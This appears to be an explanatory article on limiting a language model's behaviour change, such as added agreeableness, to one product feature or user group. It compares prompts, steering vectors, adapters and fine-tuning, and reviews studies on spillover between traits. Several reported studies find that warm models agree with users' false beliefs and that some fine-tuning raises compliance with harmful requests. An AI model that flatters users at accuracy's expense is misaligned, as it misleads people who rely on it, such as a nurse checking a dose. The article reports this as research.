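# Limiting a change in a language model's behaviour to one feature or group of users

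## What does it mean to limit a behaviour change to one feature or user?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text in response to written requests. One model often serves many features of a product, and a developer may want it to behave differently in only one feature or for only some users. The developer can write instructions, alter the model's internal calculations while it runs, or train it further. These methods differ in how far the change spreads beyond the intended feature or users, how long it lasts, and whether the developer can undo it.

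A company that sells software to medical clinics might use the same model to answer customers in a support chat, help programmers connect the software to other systems, answer staff questions about medicines and search the manuals. Suppose the support team thinks the chat sounds curt and asks for an assistant that is warmer and slower to argue. That seems reasonable for a customer who is annoyed about an invoice. In the coding feature, it would be a nuisance, because a programmer who has misdiagnosed a bug needs to be told. In the medicines feature, it could hurt someone. If a nurse types a wrong dose and asks whether it looks right, the model can be warm but should still correct the dose.

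Agreeableness in this sense is a disposition (or trait), which is a tendency that shows across many answers. A related but undesirable trait is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The scope of the change is where the company wants it to apply, in this case the support chat. A scope can also be a type of request or a group of users, such as everyone who has picked a "friendly" setting.

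In research on correcting facts inside models, *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defined the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. A successful edit changes the answers inside that set and leaves all others unchanged. Inputs near the border of the set are hard to classify. If a developer corrects what a model says about the type of one submarine, the same question about a different submarine should still get its old answer, although the two questions look almost identical. At the clinic company, a customer in the support chat might ask, between two questions about an invoice, whether a dose is safe. That request is in scope by feature but clearly not by subject, so the company has to decide which rule it means before it can judge any method.

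### Four places to make the change

A model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. For each request, the model converts the text to numbers and passes them through many layers, computing new intermediate results called activations. A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's messages, such as "You are a support assistant for clinic staff." Fine-tuning changes weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples.

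*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained weights and the architecture that uses them, and a system as the model together with its interface and surrounding configuration. A stored system prompt is therefore part of the system but not the model. Activations are temporary results, so they are not part of the lasting configuration of either.

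The clinic company could make its assistant more agreeable at any of four points. The simplest is the text the model receives, and changing it doesn't alter the model's weights. The company can add an instruction to the support chat's system prompt to use a warm and accommodating tone. Stored user memory also changes this text, since software keeps notes about a user and inserts them into later requests.

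The company could also change the model's activations with a steering vector. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) describes a common way to make one. Researchers run the model on prompts that bring out a trait and on prompts that suppress it, and use a second model to discard incoherent or off-target answers. They average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector, a list of numbers that the software adds to the activations at a chosen layer while the model writes its answer.

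A third option is to add an adapter, a small set of trained weights that attaches to a frozen model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Sun and colleagues treat an adapter as part of the model because it adjusts the model's parameters and does nothing by itself. The company could train an adapter on agreeable support conversations and load it only for the support chat.

Or it could fine-tune the model's own weights and use the fine-tuned model for every feature. Each training example would begin with the support chat's system prompt, in the hope that the model learns to use the new manner only when that prompt is present.

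The difference between these last two options depends more on how the change is turned on than on how it is stored. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, but they left the adapter on and varied only the system prompt. Used that way, an adapter behaves like a change to the shared weights.

### External switches and learned conditions

An external switch is software outside the model that determines whether a prompt, vector or adapter applies to a request. A learned condition is trained into the model, so that, if the training works, the model shows the behaviour only when some cue is present.

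An external switch can be simple. The clinic company's product already records which screen a request came from, so one line of code can select the right prompt or adapter. Scopes that depend on content need a more sophisticated switch. Mitchell and colleagues built an editor called SERAC that stores edits in a list and leaves the original model unchanged. A separate classifier estimates the probability that a new input falls within the scope of each edit. If the highest probability reaches 0.5, a second small model writes the answer using that edit. Otherwise the original model answers. The edit "Topic: bananas, Sentiment: negative" changed a small chatbot's output from declarations of love for bananas to complaints that they were too sweet. *SAKE* (2025) applies the same idea to activations, leaving them unchanged when an input falls outside the scope so that the model gives its original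 output.

The classifier in SERAC is a trained network, but it still counts as an external switch because it sits outside the model it controls. It can misclassify a medicines question as a support question, and the model then answers in the agreeable manner intended only for support. A switch that reads the feature's name from the request is much less likely to make this kind of error.

When the switch is off, the model receives the same text and runs on the same weights as before. This rules out direct context leakage, where the changed behaviour appears outside its scope, but the behaviour can still spread indirectly. If the software passes a support conversation on to the medicines feature, the text includes the agreeable replies, which may influence the model's later replies. Developers also reuse model outputs as training data, which can spread the behaviour further. OpenAI's *Where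 the goblins came from* (2026) describes this route for a verbal tic that began under one optional personality.

The guarantee also covers only requests outside the scope. On support requests the switch is on, and changing one trait can alter others. This is called trait spillover, and it can happen inside or outside the scope. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports an example from role-playing prompts. In 9 of 13 models, more agreeable personas were also more sycophantic, with an average effect of about three quarters of a standard deviation. But in one model, GPT-OSS 20B, more agreeable personas were less sycophantic, and for most of the models, taking on any persona reduced sycophancy compared with having none. Still, a company that asks for warmth should expect to check for flattery.

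A learned condition can fail in both ways. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, all with the same system prompt, in which a user correctly proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and receives praise. When the user's proposal was wrong, the fine-tuned model confirmed it 67.1% of the time under the training prompt and 46.1% of the time on average under other prompts. No training example approved a wrong answer, so one can read the result as spillover from praise to accuracy, in addition to any leakage across prompts.

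A learned condition needs no routing software, and a model may pick up on cues that no simple rule could catch, such as a user's distress. The drawback is that the same weights determine both when to behave differently and how. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) points out that the weight-editing methods ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all alter shared parameters. Mitchell and colleagues found that earlier editors, which handled both decisions inside the model's weights, could not distinguish facts that followed from an edit from facts that did not. They suspected this was because those editors relied on gradients, which are calculations of how each weight should change to fit a given example and may carry too little information about distant but related inputs. SERAC uses a separate small network for each decision, which they expected to reduce interference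 between the two. Their evidence comes from small models and from facts rather than dispositions, so it supports the general worry more than any particular leak rate for agreeableness.

### Putting numbers on it

Zhao and colleagues measure how closely a trained behaviour stays with its training prompt by a quantity they call narrowness:

narrowness = score in the training context − average score in the other contexts

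The score can be any measure of the behaviour, such as the percentage of answers that show it. The average leaves out prompts that explicitly tell the model to show the behaviour, since a model that becomes agreeable when told to is only following instructions. For the sycophancy experiment above, narrowness is 67.1 − 46.1 = 21 percentage points.

In this example with invented numbers, the clinic company scores the model's agreeableness from 0 to 100 in each feature, before and after fine-tuning the model for the support chat.

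| Feature | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support chat | 10 | 80 | +70 |
| Coding help | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Medicines | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| Manual search | 10 | 10 | 0 |

After tuning, the other three features average 20, so narrowness is 80 − 20 = 60. The formula leaves out the "before" column, which shows how much of the change leaked. Agreeableness rose by 70 points inside the scope and by an average of 10 points outside it, so one seventh of the change leaked. If the other three features had scored 20, 30 and 10 all along, narrowness would still be 60, but nothing would have leaked.

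The formula also can't distinguish a model that scores 80 everywhere from one that scores 10 everywhere because the training did nothing, since both have a narrowness of zero. The average can hide the most important score, too. In the table, the medicines feature's score changed twice as much as the average, and this was the feature the company least wanted to change. It makes sense to report narrowness together with each feature's score and the scores from before the change.

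Persistence is how long a change lasts, whether through a long conversation, across separate sessions, or through later rounds of training. Reversibility is whether the old behaviour returns once the developer removes the change. A prompt applies for as long as the software keeps sending it, and the developer can delete it. *SAKE* likewise lets a developer remove one edit with limited effect on the others. Fine-tuned weights stay changed for every feature until someone replaces them. A developer who kept a copy of the old weights can restore them, but loses everything useful that was trained in afterwards. Training out the unwanted behaviour while keeping the rest is harder.

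### What is supposed to stay the same

The company wants the assistant's general character to survive the change, so it needs a way to measure that character. A natural starting point is the default persona, the character a model shows when it has no special instructions. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, located this persona in three open models. They recorded activations while each model answered questions as itself, and again while it played 275 roles such as consultant, jester and ghost. They then compared the default with 240 traits. The defaults differed, with Gemma's lying close to "calm" and "methodical" and Llama's to "patient" and "diplomatic".

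The models' default character also varied with the conversation. Coding and how-to requests kept the models near their usual persona, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature pulled them away from it. Because character varies this way even before any tuning, a fair test has to compare each setting before and after the change.

*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), a paper on simulated survey respondents, starts from a formula used in personality psychology, Y = τ + s(X) + ε. Behaviour Y is the sum of a stable level τ, a response s to the situation X, and noise ε. In these terms, the clinic company is asking to raise s(X) for agreeableness when X is the support chat, and to leave τ unchanged. If τ rises, every feature becomes more agreeable.

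How much a trait seems to vary between settings also depends on how it is measured. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave models the same personality prompts in four settings: small talk, a refund dispute, a joint ranking task and a conversation with someone upset. When a language model rated the dialogues, its ratings showed weaker personality differences in the dispute and the conversation with someone upset. A count of positive-emotion words did not show this variation, because it separated agreeable from disagreeable agents almost equally in every setting, at about 10.3 against 4.6.

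Other researchers measure behaviour differently. *PTCBENCH* (2026) gives models a standard personality questionnaire before and after a scenario such as losing a job. *Open Character Training* (2025) offers a model random pairs from a list of 144 traits and has it adopt one from each pair without saying which. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits across clinical conversation, general style, elementary education and agentic tasks. Questionnaires are easy to repeat, but answers to realistic requests seem the better evidence here because they are closer to what customers see.

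*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that models tuned to follow instructions score as highly agreeable without any steering. The table above uses starting scores of 10 to keep the arithmetic simple, but a real assistant would probably start much nearer the top of the scale. A leak can then go unnoticed because the score has little room to rise.

The clinic company also has to decide which differences count as a change of character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, states that tone can adapt to the setting but character and values should remain stable. A more agreeable model might say "that dose is too high" more gently, which changes only its tone, or it might accept the dose, which changes more than tone. The clinic company would therefore want to score warmth separately from agreement with false statements,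 and to score a few traits it doesn't want to change. With five traits in four features, it would have twenty scores to compare before and after, only one of which the support team asked to change.

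## Can a model be made more agreeable without changing other traits?

Present evidence suggests that making a model more agreeable changes some of its other traits. Researchers can make a model warmer while its general knowledge and arithmetic stay about the same, but the warmer model is often less likely to tell users that they are wrong. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the warmth and how much from retraining of any kind. The clinic company has this problem even if the new manner stays within the support chat, because customers there also ask questions that have right and wrong answers.

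### Warmer answers and more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran the most direct test in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They defined warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers with more empathy, informal wording and validation, telling it to keep the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after the second pass.

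The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medical knowledge. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on disinformation, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The gap between the warm and original models changed when the researchers added sentences in which the user mentioned a feeling, an attitude towards the model or a mistaken belief.

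| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. At the clinic company, an upset nurse who believes a wrong dose is right would fall into the last row of the table.

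A company that ran only ordinary tests on its tuned model would probably miss the damage. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The one exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

### Is warmth the cause?

Any further training can damage a model, so a higher error rate after warmth training doesn't prove that warmth is responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the test conditions.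 The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.43 points to 6.99.

This is good evidence that the tone of the training text matters, but weaker evidence that warm text does more harm than ordinary text, because neither version kept the original wording. A direct style might improve accuracy enough to hide some damage caused by the training itself.

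Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison. They rebuilt the dataset to about ten times its size, with 15,870 conversations, and trained two versions of three small models: a plain version on the original answers and a warm version on warm rewrites of them. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed, first for the plain version and then for the warm one. MASK, the source of the disinformation questions in the *Nature* study, is used here to measure whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has expressed elsewhere, and whether those beliefs are true.

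| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| Honesty (MASK) | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

The warm version did worse than the plain one in only four of the twelve comparisons. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long chats, and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

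The two studies conflict less than one would expect from their titles. Shi and colleagues trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, and the only model in their study whose general knowledge declined was the smallest. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any retraining of this kind, while larger ones may mostly keep it unless the training text is warm. Training the larger models on the plain answers would settle the matter, but nobody has done this yet.

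A second experiment by Shi and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with their paper's title. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks, and made every answer warm. Scores for misconceptions, trivia and medicine then stayed within three points of the original models' scores, but honesty on MASK fell by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. The experiment had no plain version for comparison, so some of that fall could come from the training itself rather than the warmth. However, a version whose tone varied with the task scored higher on MASK in all three models, which suggests that uniform warmth contributed to the fall. The uniformly warm models could still answer the factual questions but were less honest under pressure, which a quiz of isolated facts wouldn't detect.

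### When the warmth comes from a prompt

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so any harm it does can't come from retraining. Ibrahim and colleagues prompted Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o with the same warmth instructions they had used to rewrite their fine-tuning data. Accuracy also tended to fall with the prompt, but by less than after fine-tuning and less consistently across models and tasks. It fell most when users stated false beliefs, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

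Shi and colleagues found that the effect of such a prompt depends heavily on the model and the task. It cut GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut accuracy in medical reasoning from 43.4% to 21.7% but raised the maths score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt led the model to work step by step. Of the eight prompts they tried on GPT-4o-mini, the one that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones gave the best trivia score.

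These prompts asked for warmth, but *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* reports the largest experiment on agreeableness itself. In it, 13 small open models played 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated every character on a 40-item agreeableness questionnaire, then replied in character to 4,950 messages that stated an opinion and invited agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters tended to be more sycophantic. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

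The same model's sycophancy score averaged 0.05 when it played a character, compared with 0.36 without one. About 99% of the characters scored clearly below 0.36, so even most of the agreeable ones were less sycophantic than the plain assistant. Most of the other models showed a smaller drop, though Gemma 3 1B's average rose from 0.37 to 0.59. A company that replaces a curt persona with a warm one should therefore expect more sycophancy, but a company that adds a warm persona where it had none may well get less.

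It is unclear how far this applies to a support chat. The messages contained opinions, so agreement was not necessarily a mistake, and software classified the replies by matching keywords. A character described as confrontational is also just following instructions when it disagrees. The system-prompt test by Ibrahim and colleagues is a better guide to the likely effect on accuracy because its answers can be checked.

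Which part of friendliness a developer asks for may also matter. Psychologists commonly describe personality by five traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) set each trait with adjectives in the system prompt. Prompts for high extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 to 9.4 points in three models. A prompt for medium agreeableness raised Llama-4's TruthfulQA score by 9.2 points and lowered its general knowledge score by only 0.9. Assistants tend to be highly agreeable by default, so this prompt probably made Llama-4 less agreeable.

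### Measuring spillover across 24 traits

Studies of warmth raise one trait and measure a few others. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised each of 24 traits in turn and measured all the others. The traits included agreeableness, sycophancy, cooperation, honesty and power-seeking. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

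They raised the traits in four ways: a system prompt, eight worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored each answer for the trait and the score served as the reward. A judge model then rated the altered model's answers from 0 to 100 on every trait. The spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in B when the researchers raise A:

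S(A → B) = z_B(after raising A) − z_B(before)

Here z_B is the model's average score for trait B on a stretched scale. For an answer with judge score s, the researchers compute ln(q / (1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5) / 101. They average this over the test questions and divide by the trait's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores vary. The logarithm magnifies changes near the ends of the scale, which makes small rises in agreeableness easier to see. A rise in s from 50 to 54 adds 0.16 to the logarithm, whereas a rise from 95 to 99 adds 1.34.

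Across 237 successful runs, the other traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the intended one (median ratio 0.27). If a developer raises agreeableness by 2 units, the other 23 traits will typically move by about half a unit on average, some up and some down. Runs that moved the intended trait further also tended to move the others more, so a smaller change is likely to have smaller side effects.

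The average spillover from fine-tuning doesn't show which traits will change. Hunter and colleagues tried several ways to predict the pattern of spillover, and scored each by the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual spillover (1 means a perfect match in order, 0 means no correlation).

| Basis for the forecast | Correlation with spillover from fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
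| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| How the traits correlate in people | 0.32 |

The clinic company could use the result in the second row before paying for fine-tuning. It could write a system prompt for the same trait, see which other scores change, and treat that as a rough forecast. Worked examples in the prompt were much less dependable, forecasting well for the base model (0.67) but poorly for the assistant version (0.16).

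Fine-tuning for cooperation had some counterintuitive side effects. It lowered agreeableness and care for the user. It also raised punitiveness by 0.62 and compliance with harmful requests, such as requests for help retaliating against a particular person, by 0.84.

These figures come from one run per combination of trait, method and model, so the result for any single pair of traits could be due to chance, although the cooperation results had the same sign in all three models. The 50 example answers also never express only one trait. A cooperative answer has a tone and a level of confidence, which the model may also learn.

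### Why do traits move together?

One explanation is that models learn the connection between warmth and accommodation from people. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warm language and accommodating behaviour probably occur together in training text. They add that human raters, whose preferences help train assistants, may reward warmth over correctness.

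Human personality predicts only a little of the spillover: the correlation of 0.32 rises to just 0.41 for the pairs of traits that are most closely related in people. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Facebook posts by people with known personality scores to generate 100,000 short dialogues, then trained Llama models on these either to imitate one level of a trait or to prefer it over its opposite. This training brought the correlations among the models' traits closer to those in people than prompting did. Yet the 70-billion-parameter model that learned high agreeableness by imitation scored 54.4 on TruthfulQA, slightly above the 51.6 of the one that learned low agreeableness, so human-like agreeableness evidently doesn't have to bring more falsehoods. For extraversion the order was reversed, with 54.5 for high and 56.7 for low. Preference training produced gaps in the same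 directions, but wider. Together with the prompt results of Fitz and colleagues, this hints that the outgoing, chatty side of warmth reduces accuracy more than the considerate side does, though the gaps after imitation training are small.

Another explanation is that training shifts the whole persona. A model learns many possible characters from its training text, and examples of one trait shift it towards characters who would have that trait, along with their other traits. If so, traits should change in groups, and Hunter and colleagues found three groups that recurred in all three models. Agreeableness was grouped with care for the user and for animals, while sycophancy was in a different group, with narcissism, risk-taking and power-seeking. Since the statistical method looks for groups that vary independently of each other, this is mildly encouraging for making a model more agreeable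 without making it more sycophantic.

However, the persona account doesn't easily explain the differences between methods. If raising a trait only selected a character, the training method shouldn't matter much, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produced patterns that correlated at only 0.42. The account also doesn't easily explain the cooperation result, because few characters are both cooperative and vengeful. Hunter and colleagues consider it broadly right but far from complete.

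The simplest explanation is drift, the changes that fine-tuning causes whatever its target. Hunter and colleagues averaged the effects of training Qwen3.5-9B for all the other traits and found that the model usually came to care less about the user, by 0.99, and to comply more with harmful requests, by 0.56. Both shifts resemble the cooperation result, so drift may account for part of it. Training on examples chosen to express nothing in particular had weaker effects in the same direction. The drift also had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the assistant and its base version, as if fine-tuning had partly undone the model's training as an assistant.

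Drift is consistent with the losses that Shi and colleagues saw after training on plain answers. It would also explain why all ten of the 70-billion-parameter models that Li and colleagues trained by imitation, agreeable or not, scored below the untrained model's 58.6 on TruthfulQA. But four of the ten that they trained on preferences scored above it, so such losses aren't inevitable. Drift also can't be the only cause, because a warm system prompt raises error rates without changing any weights. Most plausibly, drift and a real link between warmth and accommodation both contribute, in proportions that vary with the model and the training data.

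The source of the training data also affects the trained model's traits. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues had different models write the example answers, and the trained model's traits tended to shift towards those of the model that wrote them. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, but only 0.38, no better than chance, for a Nemotron model. If a company uses another model to write its agreeable support conversations, its own model may therefore pick up some of that model's other traits.

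### Can a model be warm and honest?

To show that a model can be made warmer without becoming less accurate, researchers would have to train copies of one model on warm, plain and cold versions of the same conversations. The copy trained on warm conversations would have to seem warmer to users without making more errors than the copy trained on plain ones. The test would also need to include sad users with mistaken beliefs, since a model could stay accurate on neutral questions but make more errors with these users.

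A single sycophancy score isn't enough for such a test, because a model can improve its score by becoming cold. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for longer conversations, therefore separately scores whether the model's judgements follow the evidence and whether it acknowledges the user's feelings accurately and respectfully. In one scenario, a frustrated team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A model can fail by ignoring the frustration, or by acknowledging it and then agreeing, without evidence, that the delay was deliberate.

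*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) draws a further distinction for models trained to be empathetic. If such a model approves of users' conduct more often, it may have lowered its standard for everyone, or it may have become worse at telling which users are at fault. A developer could perhaps correct a lower standard by making the model stricter with everyone, but if the model can't tell who is at fault, making it stricter would only make it unfair to more people.

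Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried something similar. They reasoned that users in ordinary chat data rarely put pressure on the assistant, so it can be both warm and compliant, and a model learns the two together. They rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, and the assistant's replies to be warm and calming. All four models they trained became warmer and less likely to answer harmful requests. Rewriting only the users' messages also made the models safer but didn't reliably make them warmer.

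The result is promising but limited. Only three of the eight safety differences from ordinary warmth training passed the corrected threshold for statistical significance. General knowledge scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points. Cheung and Yang counted a reply as harmful if it lacked the usual refusal phrases. In their example of a warm refusal, the model responds to a question about torture by claiming not to understand it, which is safe and polite but not candid. They also didn't test whether the models correct users' false beliefs.

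They also looked for the link inside the models by measuring the angle between a direction in the activations for warmth and one for compliance. In Llama-3.1-8B the two directions were similar before training, with a cosine of 0.846 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Training on the new data lowered the cosine to 0.026. But ordinary warmth training lowered it to 0.029, so this measurement can't explain why one method was safer than the other.

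Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, give another reason to think separation is possible. They prompted the model Gemma-2 to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. A simple classifier reading the model's activations distinguished the three perfectly from the 14th layer on, while a judge reading only the replies was right 57.8% of the time. Perhaps the classifier was partly detecting the different prompts, but it still reached 96.7% when the situation alone created the pressure. The three kinds of sycophancy also shared one dominant direction, and removing the directions specific to each kind changed the model's output by less than 7%. Developers therefore can't yet use this finding to remove flattery without losing warmth.

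Shi and colleagues varied the tone of their training data by task. Answers about maths, logic and law were direct, answers to users who pressed a mistaken view were firm, medical answers were professional, and only emotional support was warm. On MASK, the resulting models scored higher than uniformly warm ones, by 15 points for Llama, 29 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek. The share of non-sycophantic answers from Llama rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, the largest gain from any of their fine-tuning runs, but the model still sided with the user more than 90% of the time. The best of their system prompts did better, at about 23%. The uniformly warm versions scored highest for empathy in 17 of 18 comparisons, which covered three models and six measures.

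This is a learned condition, because the model itself has to recognise the kind of request. Shi and colleagues assigned one tone to each source of training examples, so a medical question was always professional and a distressed message was always warm. The upset nurse with the wrong dose sends a message that is both medical and distressed, and the training data contains no rule for choosing between the two tones.

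## Do prompt instructions keep a disposition in its setting?

A prompt instruction is the easiest change to confine to one feature, because its direct effect ends when the software stops sending the text. It is less dependable inside the feature, because prompted traits tend to fade over long conversations and a prompt can only partly override what a model has learned in training. The replies a model writes under a prompt can also remain after the prompt is removed.

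### How text changes behaviour without changing weights

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from everything before it. If the clinic company puts "use a warm and accommodating tone" ahead of a customer's question, the instruction changes the activations for all the later text and makes warmer words more likely.

Some algebra shows what this does to one layer of the model. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Without the prompt the input is a vector a, and with the prompt it is a + d. Then:

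W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

If W, a and d are the single numbers 2, 3 and 1 instead of a matrix and vectors, the layer's output with the prompt is 2 × (3 + 1) = 8. Without the prompt, a weight of 2⅔ instead of 2 would also produce 8. The prompt therefore has the same effect as a small change to the weights, as *Learning without training* (2025) explains for a simple version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to newer designs. In a test on the model Gemma 3, a copy with altered weights and no prompt generated the same text as the original with the prompt.

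The real weights never change, though. When there is no prompt, d is zero, and so is ΔW. ΔW also depends on a, so it is different for each piece of text the model processes. If the clinic company deletes the instruction, the next conversation will start exactly as it would have before the instruction was added.

### Presets and custom instructions

ChatGPT and Claude both let users choose how the assistant talks to them. OpenAI offers six personalities besides the default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, users can also set warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji use to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* covers instructions users write themselves, and its *Projects in ChatGPT* covers instructions for a group of related chats. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features*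 describes a similar division.

| Setting | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT personality | All chats, including existing ones |
| ChatGPT warmth and enthusiasm | The current chat and new ones |
| ChatGPT custom instructions | All chats |
| ChatGPT project instructions | Chats in that project, where they override custom instructions |
| Claude profile preferences | All conversations |
| Claude project instructions | Chats in that project |

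Claude also has styles, which users can switch between to change the tone and format of its answers. Most of these settings stay on when the user moves from one task to another. Only project instructions resemble what the clinic company wants, which is a manner limited to one place. As a developer, the company would instead use system prompts, which OpenAI recommends for an effect like that of custom instructions.

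OpenAI also intends a personality not to affect some kinds of content. If a user who has chosen Friendly asks for code to calculate shipping costs, the code should be plain and functional, though the text around it can still change. In OpenAI's examples, the Cynical personality introduces a simple maze game with a joke about Pac-Man, while Efficient gives no introduction. The user chooses the personality in a setting outside the model, but the model presumably has to determine which parts of an answer the personality should affect.

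OpenAI says a personality changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. Developers should test whether this holds for their own prompts, because warm system prompts tended to lower accuracy in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues.

### Prompted traits fade

*Persona Cartography* (2026) compared three ways of lowering openness, one of the Big Five traits, in Llama-3.1-8B over 15-turn conversations: a system prompt, an adapter trained to suppress openness, and activation capping, which limits how far a model's activations can move in a chosen direction. The system prompt lowered openness at first, but it drifted back to the unmodified model's level. With the adapter or activation capping, openness stayed low throughout.

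This was a small test, with two runs of ten conversations for each method. The researchers caution that they didn't calibrate the methods to equal strength, so the effect of a more forceful prompt might have lasted longer. A result for lowering openness also may not hold for raising agreeableness.

There is broader evidence for the fading itself. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested seven models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They describe each reply as

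r_t = f(p, h_{t−1}, u_t)

where p is the system prompt, h_{t−1} is the conversation so far and u_t is the user's latest message. The prompt stays the same while the conversation grows.

The system prompts told the models to play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue to ten lengths, from nothing to the full conversation, and asked the same test questions after each. As the dialogues got longer, the models' Big Five scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. The shift was larger in the dialogues with ordinary requests. The dialogues fit well within the models' context windows, so the system prompt hadn't dropped out.

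Few support chats come close to 100 rounds, which is longer than 99.99% of the dialogues in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. However, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds. They suspected attention decay. A transformer divides its attention among all the text it has received, so the system prompt's share tends to shrink as the conversation grows. If this causes the drift, repeating the instruction later in the conversation should help.

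The model's own replies may contribute too. A shortbread recipe contains little of HAL 9000's character, and each such answer becomes part of the text the model continues. This would explain why ordinary requests weakened the personas faster. It can't be the whole explanation, because the personas also faded in the interviews.

Training may make a persona last longer but doesn't make it permanent. *Point of Order* (2025) compared prompted and fine-tuned models in long simulations of public meetings and measured how accurately the simulated speakers' words could be matched to the right person. Between early and late turns, accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for the prompted models and 0.080 for the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons.

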